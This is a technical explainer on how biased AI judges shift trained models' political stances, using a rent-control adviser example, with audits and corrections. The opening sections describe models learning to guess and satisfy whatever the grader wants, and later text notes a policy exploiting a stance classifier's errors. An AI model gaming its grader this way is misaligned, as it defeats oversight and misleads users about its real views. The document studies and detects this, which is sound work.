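Apollo Research's framework for training pressures, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts that making training more varied without adding compute favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

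Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates, and each update that rewards a behavior multiplies the odds of that behavior by 1.001. If every task is about housing, a habit of supporting rent control and a general strategy of guessing what the grader wants can both benefit from all 10,000 updates, and the odds of each grow about 22,000-fold. The habit probably ends up more common because it was more common at the start. If the tasks are spread equally over 100 subjects, the habit benefits from only 100 updates and its odds grow by about 10%, while guessing still benefits from all 10,000.

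A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In the model, enough variety in training makes reasoning about reward dominate, even when it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

The rise in o3 fits this prediction but doesn't test it, because nobody compared o3 with a less varied training run of the same size. If the prediction is right, it creates a trade-off for the adviser. Training on many subjects with different rubrics dilutes any one lean, but it may also teach the policy to look for whichever lean the current rubric has.

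### Testing the adviser

An auditor can adapt the contrastive test to find out whether the adviser's support for rent control is a habit or a guess:

1. Write one set of documents in which the grader rewards support for rent control and the city council wants opposition, and a second set with the two positions exchanged.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the starting policy on each set, and do the same with the trained adviser.
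3. Ask each copy directly what the grader and the council prefer, to check that it learned the claims.
4. Put ordinary residents' questions about rent control to all four copies, with no mention of grading, and classify the stances.
5. Calculate the gap for the starting policy and for the trained adviser.

Documents about rent control need more care than those about quotation marks, because an explanation of why the grader favours rent control can easily become an argument for it. The auditor should give both authorities reasons for their positions and use the same reasons in both sets of documents. Each copy then gets the same arguments for and against rent control, with only the names attached to the two sides changed.

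Here are some possible results for an adviser that supported rent control in 76% of its answers before this fine-tuning. The percentages count only answers that take a side.

| Model | Support if the grader favours it | Support if the grader opposes it | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52% | 48% | 0.2 |
| Trained adviser, mostly habit | 77% | 75% | 0.1 |
| Trained adviser, some of both | 82% | 66% | 0.9 |
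| Trained adviser, mostly guessing | 85% | 35% | 2.4 |

A larger gap after training could also mean that the adviser has become more responsive to authorities in general. Repeating the test with no grader, only the council against a residents' association, would show whether it has. If the gap between those two grows just as much, the result isn't specific to the grader.

A small gap also needs checking, because models in the o3 experiments sometimes recalled the documents when asked about them but did not use them during a task. The auditor can fine-tune another copy of the adviser to follow the grader's stated preferences on other subjects, then run the same test on it. If the test doesn't detect reward-seeking in that copy, a small gap in the real adviser is not good evidence of a habit.

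If the adviser is guessing what the grader wants, the 76% applies only to its answers to prompts like those in the audit. The adviser may take one stance on a questionnaire that looks like a grading exercise and another in reply to a resident's hurried message about a rent increase, so the auditor should measure stances with both kinds of prompt and report the results separately.

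## Loss of variety in opinions within and across models

A judge's lean can reduce the variety of opinions people hear in two ways. One model may come to give the same stance in nearly every answer, so a resident who asks the city's adviser model about rent control twice hears the same view both times. Different models may also come to hold the same stance, so a resident who asks another city's adviser hears that view again. Either can happen without the other. For example, if five models always support rent control and five always oppose it, each model always gives the same stance, but the group still includes both views.

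### Measuring the two losses

To measure variety within a model, an auditor can ask the same question several times and count how often two answers take the same stance. If the answers split 40% support, 20% neutral and 40% oppose, two of them agree 36% of the time (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4²). If they split 88% support and 12% oppose, two of them agree 79% of the time.

The auditor should measure how much the answers to each question vary, then average across questions. Suppose an adviser always sides with tenants on half of the housing questions and with landlords on the other half. Its pooled answers would split 50–50, even though it never varies its answer to any one question.

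The auditor can measure variety between models by comparing their support shares on the same questions, or by counting the questions on which their most common stances differ. Repeated training runs show how much of any difference is due to chance.

For a yes-or-no stance, one formula covers both kinds of variety:

variance of all answers = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p,

where p is each model's support share. The first term is the variety within models, and the second is the variety between them.

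### Three models and one judge

Suppose three models support rent control in 30%, 50% and 70% of their answers, and the same judge then trains all three. Under the exponential formula with β = 0.1, a judge with a 55% preference for answers that support rent control adds 2 to each model's log-odds of support.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model A supports | 30% | 76.0% |
| Model B supports | 50% | 88.1% |
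| Model C supports | 70% | 94.5% |
| Spread between A and C | 40 points | 18.5 points |
| Variety within models | 0.223 | 0.113 |
| Variety between models | 0.027 | 0.006 |

Variety within the models falls by about half, and variety between them falls by more than three quarters. However, the models are exactly as far apart in log-odds as before. Their shares move closer together only because no share can exceed 100%.

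For the same reason, a common judge can push models apart on a stance that is initially rare. If the three models start at 2%, 5% and 10% support, the same judge takes them to 13%, 28% and 45%, and the spread grows from 8 percentage points to 32. Comparing log-odds as well as shares shows whether the models have really changed relative to each other.

GRPO can remove even the difference in log-odds. With very large groups and a judge that always scores support higher, all three models would end above 99% support at β = 0.1, whatever their starting levels.

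Variety can also disappear when the judge favours neither side of the debate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that a reward model with enough data and flexibility ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 40% of raters rank support first, neutral second and opposition last, and another 40% rank them in reverse. The remaining 20% put neutral first and split evenly on which side comes second. Neutral then beats each side by 60 to 40, although 80% of raters rank one of the sides first. At β = 0.1, an adviser that starts at 40% support, 20% neutral and 40% opposition ends at about 3%, 94% and 3%.

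### Similar text is not the same as similar opinions

The best-known evidence that models resemble each other is about the text they write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each model and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They turned each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum.

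Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Similarity between answers from two different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from different developers, averaged 0.81. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

These numbers look less striking next to a better baseline. The original baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas.

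Some of the similarity remains, since the original pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When asked for a metaphor involving time, the 43 models mentioned a river in 90% of their answers. But neither study has a human baseline, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

Embeddings also capture stance poorly. "Rent control keeps families in their homes" and "Rent control keeps builders from adding homes" share a topic and several words but take opposite sides. Two answers in favour of rent control may share almost no wording.

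In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that how alike models appear depends heavily on the measure. They compared 18 models on 25 measures, each scaled so that 1 means different models' answers are as alike as one model's repeated answers. The score was 0.91 for embeddings but 0.34 for a standard measure of shared wording. They also compared five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Among the measures that changed significantly, individual models became more repetitive on 17 of 22, while different models became less alike on 14 of 21. They did not measure which side an answer takes.

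*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) provided early survey-based evidence on models' opinions. More recent work suggests that models' political stances are similar but not identical. *PoliticsBench* placed seven of its eight models between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but not significantly so, and its scores varied far more. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), the models agreed on several issues, but only GPT-4o and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, matched on every issue.

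### Where post-training removes variety

Olmo 3 is one of the few models released with every intermediate checkpoint. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of its seven-billion-parameter versions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers varied in meaning. The table gives the changes as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

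| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety came from training the model to imitate example answers. The Think version lost 62% of its variety at this stage, when its examples came from just two larger models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model but trained on examples from more sources, and it typically regained about 40% of what had been lost.

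The last row is weak evidence that reinforcement learning would be harmless with a judge that scores opinions, because the rewards here were for things like correct maths and working code. DPO is a little closer to that case, because the Instruct version's preference data included pairs judged by a GPT model. Those labels may have contributed to the 23% loss. However, the Think version had little variety left for DPO to remove, so comparing the two versions can't show how much the AI judge mattered.

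On story-writing prompts, the Think version's score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, even though its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An auditor who counted only distinct phrases would conclude that variety had increased.

Some of the largest losses of variety were on questions about values. On PRISM, a dataset that includes conversations about contested values, the Think version lost 78% of its variety in meaning. Its answers still often contradicted each other, more so than the Instruct version's. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether those contradictions reflected different stances or incoherence. Classifying the stance of each answer would help settle that.

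Part of the narrowing may begin in pretraining. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked a pretrained Llama model for metaphors about time, using a prompt that opened like a chatbot's reply. Before any fine-tuning, the model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. They then fine-tuned it on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. When the model already favoured the metaphor in the examples, that metaphor's share of answers rose to between 48% and 92%. A single metaphor about food, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

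The conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one is too strong, since the model did adopt the food metaphor for time when the training data repeated it five to seven times. The conclusion also doesn't hold for opinions. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, DPO moved a mostly neutral model to either side on abortion.

### When a model can no longer argue the other side

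A model that supports rent control by default may still be useful to a landlord if it can argue against it when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether one-sided training also damages that ability. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of six such values. In most runs every label favoured the chosen side, but in some of the reinforcement learning runs the researchers reversed the labels on 25% or 45% of the questions. An AI judge rated the answers that the trained models wrote in their own words, but it did not supply the labels.

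The researchers used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and all three soon chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions. The researchers call this *default collapse*. It happened even when the model leaned the other way before training, and it spread to questions about work and family, which they had kept out of training. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 had similar effects.

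The models also lost *steerability*, the ability to take a particular side when told to. A question counted as steerable only if the model could follow instructions to take either side. Llama started out highly steerable, but by the end of SFT it could take either side on almost no questions. With DPO and reinforcement learning, steerability fell more when the KL penalty was weaker.

Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Most occurred because the models no longer recognised which answer matched the view in the instruction. When the researchers trained the final Llama models only to recognise each side's answer, steerability rose above 90% on unseen questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts were similarly worded, which may explain part of the recovery.

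Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the loss of variety in a model that writes prose. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened that ability too. An auditor should therefore ask the adviser, before and after training, to write the best case for and against rent control. People on each side can then say whether it has made their case properly.

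These results suggest that a one-sided training signal can narrow a model's range of opinions under any of the three methods. In principle, a model that imitates balanced examples should stay balanced, but reinforcement learning can amplify even a small lean.

### How much a common judge explains

Models trained by different judges can still be steered toward similar opinions. Reward models tend to rank demographic groups alike, and judges from different developers share many mistakes. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), eight models judged whether an argument would change someone's mind, and they agreed with each other considerably more than with people.

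Shared pretraining data could also make different models' answers alike. With the same chatbot-style prompt, the answers of pretrained models from three families had each narrowed, though not always to the same metaphor. All the models most often compared doubt to a shadow. But Llama most often compared time to a river, while Olmo and Qwen most often compared it to a thief.

Shared example answers are another likely cause, since Fortier and colleagues found that most of the similarity within a model was already present after SFT. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that distillation can also pass on political preferences, even through answers to maths questions.

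Some evidence suggests that models also converge in the training stages after SFT. Qiu and colleagues compared checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which start from different pretrained models. The average distance between the embeddings of their answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. A shared preference signal could have caused this, but the Allen Institute for AI developed both models, so they may also share prompts and example answers. The measure again compares the text of answers rather than the opinions in them.

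The trivia experiments by Yue and Vance come closer to isolating the judge's effect. Policies built on Llama and Qwen, trained with the same judges, both came to refuse questions about the capitals of former states, so a shared judge can give different models the same habit. Judges probably also add to the similarity in opinions that other causes have already produced, but these studies don't show how much.

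An experiment could separate the causes by combining every base model with every judge. Suppose one base model supports rent control 30% of the time and another 70%. Researchers train a copy of each under a judge that adds 2 to the log-odds of support and a second copy under a judge that subtracts 2:

| | Judge favours support | Judge favours opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Base model starting at 30% | 76% | 5% |
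| Base model starting at 70% | 95% | 24% |

Here, models with the same judge but different pretraining end about 18 points apart, while models with the same pretraining but different judges end about 70 points apart, so the judge would be the stronger influence. If pretraining mattered more, the larger differences would be between the rows.

Adding two sets of example answers, written by unrelated models, would also test imitation and distillation. That makes eight combinations, or 40 runs with five random seeds each. A third judge with its lean removed would show whether training makes the models more alike even when the scores favour neither side.

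### Feedback that drives models apart

Training on feedback doesn't always make models more alike. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on feedback from simulated users. In each pair, one model's users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's were 10% Democrats and 90% Republicans. The users preferred whichever answer had the most support from their party in Pew surveys. The researchers trained the models with DPO on 500 questions and tested them on 160 others where the parties differed widely.

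The two Qwen models gave different answers to 41% of the test questions, the two GPT-OSS models to 21%, and the two Mistral models to 12%. There were no control pairs trained with the same feedback, so some of these differences could be due to chance. But the average difference followed party lines in all five runs for each model family. The Qwen models also differed on political subjects left out of their training.

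Mixing the feedback largely stopped the divergence. In a smaller Qwen model, separate feedback led to different answers on 31.9% of questions. That share fell to 16.9% when half the simulated users came from the general population, and to 3.8% when all of them did. The researchers ran each condition only once, but the decline was steady.

They also simulated what happens over many rounds, with a simple rule for a model's political position z, from −1 (left) to 1 (right):

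new z = z + η(f − z) − λz,

where f is the average position of the model's users, η is how strongly the model responds to them, and λ is a pull back towards the centre. If two models get the same feedback, f is the same for both, and the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − η − λ each round. With the researchers' main values, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, it halves in about 11 rounds. If one audience averages −0.32 and the other 0.32, the gap instead settles at 0.05 × 0.64 / 0.06 ≈ 0.53, even if the models start out identical.

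In the full simulation, users also choose the models closest to their own views, which makes the models' audiences more one-sided. An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans provides some evidence that people do this. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

The same reasoning applies to AI judges. If two developers start with models that are evenly split on rent control, and their judges shift the log-odds of support by 2 in opposite directions, the models end at 88% and 12% support. If both judges favor rent control, both models end at 88%. Whether the judges lean the same way matters more than how many there are.

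The simulation probably overstates how much common feedback makes different models alike. Its rule moves every model towards a target, whereas in the exponential formula a judge pushes models in one direction and leaves their differences in log-odds unchanged. Both models in the mixed-feedback experiment started out identical, so it shows that shared feedback keeps identical models from diverging, but it can't show which rule is more realistic.

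A single model's answers can also diverge between groups of users. Törnberg and colleagues trained a Mistral model on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Afterwards, it gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of questions. If the city's adviser did this with tenants and landlords, its answers would look varied overall, but each resident would mostly get their own side's view. An auditor should therefore measure variety separately for each group of users.

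## Deciding what to correct, and correcting it

After an auditor has shown that the judge changed the policy's stances, the developer has to decide whether that is a fault. The developer may have wanted some of those stances, and others may follow from the evidence. Removing either kind would make the policy worse.

### Which leans are faults

In the running example, the adviser model's support for rent control rose by 22 points, and the judge's lean caused about 17 of them. The lean itself could have any of these origins:

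| Origin | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asked for it | Score the same answers without the instruction or rubric item that might explain it | Keep it if the developer would defend it in public |
| The evidence favours one side | See whether the score gap disappears when both answers are equally accurate | Keep it |
| Nobody chose it | See whether the gap remains in matched pairs on value questions | Correct it |

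Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a left lean is not an accident at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and these aims contain moral assumptions.
2. In practice, "harmless" means avoiding harm and treating people fairly, which liberals emphasise. Developers' guidelines don't tell models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives value more.
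3. "Honest" means following the best evidence or expert consensus. Denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so an honest model will contradict that side more often.
4. Left-leaning governments tend to do better by the standard of avoiding harm, with lower inequality and longer lives, for example.
5. A model that is harmless and honest must therefore lean left, and researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against alignment itself.

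The first premise is hard to dispute. The second describes what AI developers currently write in their guidelines, and they could write something else. Hagendorff concedes that a right-wing version of alignment might emphasise community, authority and sacredness, and says that current discussions don't consider these values. The lean therefore results from developers' choices, which is a weaker claim than that it is inevitable. Avoiding harm also rarely settles a policy question. Supporters of rent control point to tenants who lose their homes, and opponents point to people who can't find a home because property developers build less.

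The premise about honesty is the best supported, but it covers factual questions. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues, who found that training reward models on truth gave them a left lean. But the same models scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation and the death penalty. Honesty doesn't obviously require taking either side on the death penalty, so something besides accuracy probably affected the scores.

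The comparison of governments gives the conclusion little support. An average over many policies can't show whether a particular one works. Hagendorff also picks outcomes that the left tends to prioritise, such as inequality, emissions and military spending. Someone who cared more about economic growth or crime would pick different ones.

Hagendorff also says that real neutrality would imply moral relativism or indifference to harm. But a model can correct a false claim about vaccines and still decline to recommend for or against rent control. Although the argument is a good reason not to "balance" an answer by adding falsehoods, it gives little reason to keep a judge's unplanned preference on a value question.

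### What OpenAI and Anthropic aim for

The two developers reject a left lean as a goal. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." It counts five things as bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to engage without a good reason. OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, each asked from five political angles. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The models were less objective when responding to strongly worded liberal prompts than to strongly worded conservative ones.

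Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Anthropic rewards responses that fit certain character traits, then adds instructions on neutrality to the prompt that opens every conversation on Claude.ai. Its test compares responses to requests from opposing political perspectives. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI".

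Before training, the adviser supported rent control in 40% of its answers and opposed it in 40%. Many of those answers would already be biased under OpenAI's definition, because the adviser presents a political opinion as its own. But an adviser that argues either side equally well on request might pass Anthropic's paired test, even if it usually supports rent control when a resident asks what the city should do. Anthropic's stated aim, to help people reach their own conclusions, is stricter than its test.

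Both companies use AI models as graders, so their measurements of bias also depend on AI judges. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded some of the responses that Claude had graded. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

### Before training: balancing the pairs

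A lean is easiest to remove before the policy learns it. For DPO or reward model training, this means changing the preference pairs. Shapira and colleagues point out that only mixed pairs, in which the two answers take different stances, can create a score gap between the stances.

It is better to balance the mixed pairs than to delete them. Without them, the data would not determine the gap in reward between support and opposition, and the reward model could keep whatever gap it inherited from its base model. Suppose that 1,000 pairs each contain a supporting and an opposing answer of equal quality, and the judge picked the supporting answer in 550 of them. Dropping 100 of those 550 at random leaves 450 wins for each side. Including each matched pair twice, once with each answer as the winner, also balances the data and doesn't lose any pairs.

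Liu, Xu and colleagues found that most models trained on their balanced corpora had no strong preference, which is some evidence that balancing works as prevention. The main drawback is that someone has to classify the stance of every answer. Balancing can also discard information about quality if one side's answers won because they were better. And it can't correct for a judge that scores new answers during reinforcement learning, because those answers don't come from the balanced set.

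### Before training: correcting AI labels with human ones

A developer with a large set of AI labels can pay people to label a sample of the same pairs, then use the disagreements to correct the rest. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, built this into DPO. Their debiased version minimises

average loss with AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label).

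The first average covers the pairs with AI labels, and the second covers the human-labelled sample. The weight w adjusts for any difference between the models that wrote the two sets of answers, and equals 1 if the same model wrote both.

As an example of the correction, consider rent control. Let a be the loss when the label favours support, and b the loss when it favours opposition. If the AI judge picks support in 55% of pairs and people pick it in 50%, the loss with AI labels is 0.55a + 0.45b. The bias estimated from the human sample is 0.05a − 0.05b. Subtracting it gives 0.50a + 0.50b, the loss that human labels would have given.

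To test the method, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in existing datasets at random and restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a small Qwen model supplied the AI labels and a larger one supplied the labels that would normally come from people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows how often the trained model's text beat a fixed comparison text.

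| Task | Ordinary DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| Summaries | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Dialogue | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue, small Qwen model as judge | 72% | 79% | 84% |

These are large improvements, but random flips don't favour one side. The test with two Qwen models is closer to a real judge's bias, though it didn't measure opinions either. The researchers didn't compare debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the human-labelled fifth alone, so the results don't show how much the AI labels contributed.

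Correcting a small lean requires a fairly large human sample. If people and the judge disagree on 20% of pairs, the judge's excess preference for support, estimated from 1,000 human-labelled pairs, has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Training would amplify even that error. At β = 0.1, a leftover preference of 51.4% would move an evenly split adviser to 64% support.

The method also corrects labels towards the raters' preferences, which may not be balanced. If 60% of the raters favour rent control, so will 60% of perfectly corrected labels. Under the exponential formula with β = 0.1, an adviser that was evenly split before training would then favour rent control 98% of the time. Recruiting equal numbers of tenants and landlords would help, but choosing the raters is then a political decision, which the developer should make openly.

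Some easier fixes to the judge are unreliable. In Elle's tests, telling a reward model to take a particular viewpoint barely changed its scores. Taking a majority vote of five judges did not remove the mistakes they shared.

### During training: a penalty on the favoured stance

If the judge scores answers during training, the developer can adjust the scores. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest adjustment that stops a policy from agreeing with users' false beliefs more often than it did before training. They proved that exactly one of the policies meeting this condition is closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They also proved that the developer can obtain this policy by subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with the user.

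The same mathematics can cover agreement with the *judge*, although this is an adaptation that Shapira and colleagues did not propose or test. Let g be 1 if an answer takes the stance the judge favours, and 0 otherwise. Then

corrected score = score − λg, with λ = max(0, β × ln(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(score/β) for the starting policy's answers with and without that stance. In the example of a judge with a 55% preference, m₁/m₀ is 7.4 and β is 0.1, so λ is 0.20. The penalty equals the lean, and an evenly split adviser stays evenly split.

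When the two sides also differ in quality, the penalty and the lean are no longer equal. In the earlier case where the judge adds 0.2 for support but the adviser's opposing answers score 0.3 more for quality, the developer has three choices at β = 0.1:

| Adjustment to supporting answers | Final support, starting at 50% |
|---|---|
| None, since support isn't growing and λ is therefore 0 | 27% |
| Subtract the judge's lean of 0.2 | 5% |
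| Add 0.1, to keep support where it started | 50% |

The right choice depends on why the opposing answers score better. If they use the evidence more accurately, the developer should remove the lean and let support fall. If the adviser only writes more fluently on that side, keeping the shares fixed makes more sense.

A separate penalty for every question would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single λ for all questions. For opinions, one λ per topic is safer, because a judge that favours regulation on housing and opposes it on taxation could have an average lean of zero.

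The penalty requires a classifier that identifies each answer's stance during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that writers often convey a stance through selective framing, which makes soft endorsement hard to tell from neutrality, and that the model being trained may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. For example, the adviser could stop recommending rent control but describe only its benefits. Shapira and colleagues' evidence for the penalty is theoretical, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, where subtracting a measure of agreement made sycophancy less common under best-of-N selection.

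GRPO makes a slightly wrong penalty more harmful. If the true lean is 0.22 and the penalty is 0.20, GRPO's standardisation can make the remaining gap of 0.02 affect training as much as the original lean would have. Dr GRPO avoids this.

### During training: controlling variety separately

Slocum and colleagues address amplification instead of the lean. The KL penalty does two jobs at once, because it keeps the policy's answers varied and also keeps them close to what the starting policy would write. Their method gives each job its own weight. The policy maximises

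average score + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy,

where entropy measures how varied the policy's answers are, and cross-entropy measures how improbable the starting policy would find them. Setting α = β gives the ordinary KL penalty. For a judge that prefers an answer with probability p, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

The table applies this with β = 0.1 to a judge with a 55% preference for support. For simplicity, it treats each stance as a single answer.

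| α | Starting at 50% support | Starting at 1% support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary KL penalty) | 88% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 37% |
| 1 | 55% | 44% |

At α = 1, an evenly split adviser ends up with the judge's own 55–45 split, so it still echoes the judge's opinion but doesn't amplify it. A larger α also makes the starting policy's rare answers more common, including some that were rare because they were bad. It weakens the reward for good writing too, because the whole score counts for less.

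Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that, for the same gain in variety, the method kept quality higher than raising the sampling temperature did. It worked best with α between β and 1, because quality fell at high values. In one of their examples α was twice β, which would still leave the adviser at 73%. The method is therefore more useful combined with a correction for the lean than as a substitute for one.

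### During training: rewarding consistency

A developer can also reward even-handedness directly. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, after observing that models often treat matching requests differently. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam it refused a blanket attack and added many more qualifications. A test that looks only for stated opinions can miss this kind of bias.

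Their training uses two kinds of prompt, with Gemini 3.1 Pro judging the answers to both:

- For prompts that test framing, Gemini first writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning example for the topic. The judge places the policy's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward is highest at 3. The training program multiplies that reward by a second score for helpfulness, so a vague answer earns little even if it is balanced.
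- For prompts that test helpfulness, the judge gives more points to answers that engage directly with the request, and fewer to refusals and heavy hedging.

Phan and colleagues say that either reward alone would fail. Rewarding only balance pushes the policy towards cautious answers with little content, and rewarding only helpfulness pushes it to adopt any slant in the prompt.

The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO and about 1,000 prompts, then had GPT-5.5 grade it. Its score rose from 21% to 62% for consistent framing and from 52% to 95% for helpfulness. It beat every leading model they tested on both measures. On Anthropic's public set of paired requests, which used quite different prompts, it rose from 82% to 98%. The effect on its policy preferences was less clear, since the researchers describe them as more centrist but also as within the same range as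 before.

This is the most direct evidence that training can reduce a political slant, but the reward still comes from an AI judge. If Gemini's right-leaning examples are milder than its left-leaning ones, the midpoint is left of centre and the policy is trained to treat that point as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked the examples for this but didn't try examples written by people. They also note that the midpoint between two sides isn't necessarily where most people stand. For the adviser, tenants' and landlords' groups could each write the example for their own side.

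### After training: removing a preference

If training has already finished, the quickest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt. Phan and colleagues tried Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions on Claude models. The models' framing became more consistent, but their helpfulness fell by about as much.

More training can change the preference itself, but the result depends heavily on the method. Liu, Xu and colleagues made 11 versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. At one extreme, a version always gave the most common answer among Republicans; at the other, a version gave the most common answer among Democrats 99% of the time. They then trained each version further on mixtures of the two groups' answers.

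A second round of SFT brought all 11 versions to an even split, with Democrats' answers making up somewhere between 40% and 60% of the new data. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started, and the most partisan ones needed data with a clear majority from the other side. For some starting versions, no mixture restored balance when the training path included GRPO. Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the least effective.

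The exponential formula explains the DPO result. With balanced labels the score gap is zero, so the optimal policy is the starting policy, with its existing preference unchanged. At β = 0.1, bringing an adviser from 88% support back to 50% would require labels that favour opposition by 55 to 45, the reverse of the judge's original lean. Real runs may need a larger majority because they usually stop before reaching the optimum. SFT trains the model to imitate its examples directly and has no term to preserve the old preference.

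SFT was also among the methods that most amplified an imbalance, so a slightly unbalanced set of corrective examples could push the adviser too far the other way. A second round of SFT might also undo improvements in writing or accuracy from earlier training. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured multiple-choice answers to opinion questions, so their results don't show how much quality would suffer.

A corrected preference may also be less stable. The researchers tried to change the models' answers with interventions such as prompt injection, which adds text to the prompt to override the model's usual behaviour. Answers changed more often in models that had been neutral after their first stage, or that had reversed their first preference in a later stage. An auditor should therefore test the corrected adviser both with plain questions and with residents who push for one side.

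### When one correction creates another bias

Fixing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted points for length. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four runs of each. Under the strongest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the change.

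This happens because the qualities a judge rewards tend to occur together. Cutting words also removes hedges such as "I'm not certain", and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Once extra length no longer raises the score, training shifts the policy toward other qualities that do.

Repeating the judge's audit won't reveal this. Lamparth and colleagues constructed four cases with the same judge, the same correction and the same audit data, but different starting policies. One correction succeeded, one succeeded but also shifted another bias, one replaced the old bias with a new one, and one went too far and made the answers worse. Every score computed from the audit data was identical in all four cases, even when the true quality of each answer was known. Telling the cases apart required answers that the policies gave after training. They also reviewed 30 published works on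 correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that a correction had replaced one bias with another.

An average can also hide the problem. One published correction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across a set of prompts. But among answers to the *same* prompt, four leading reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. A stance correction could fail in the same way if opposite leans on different questions average to zero.

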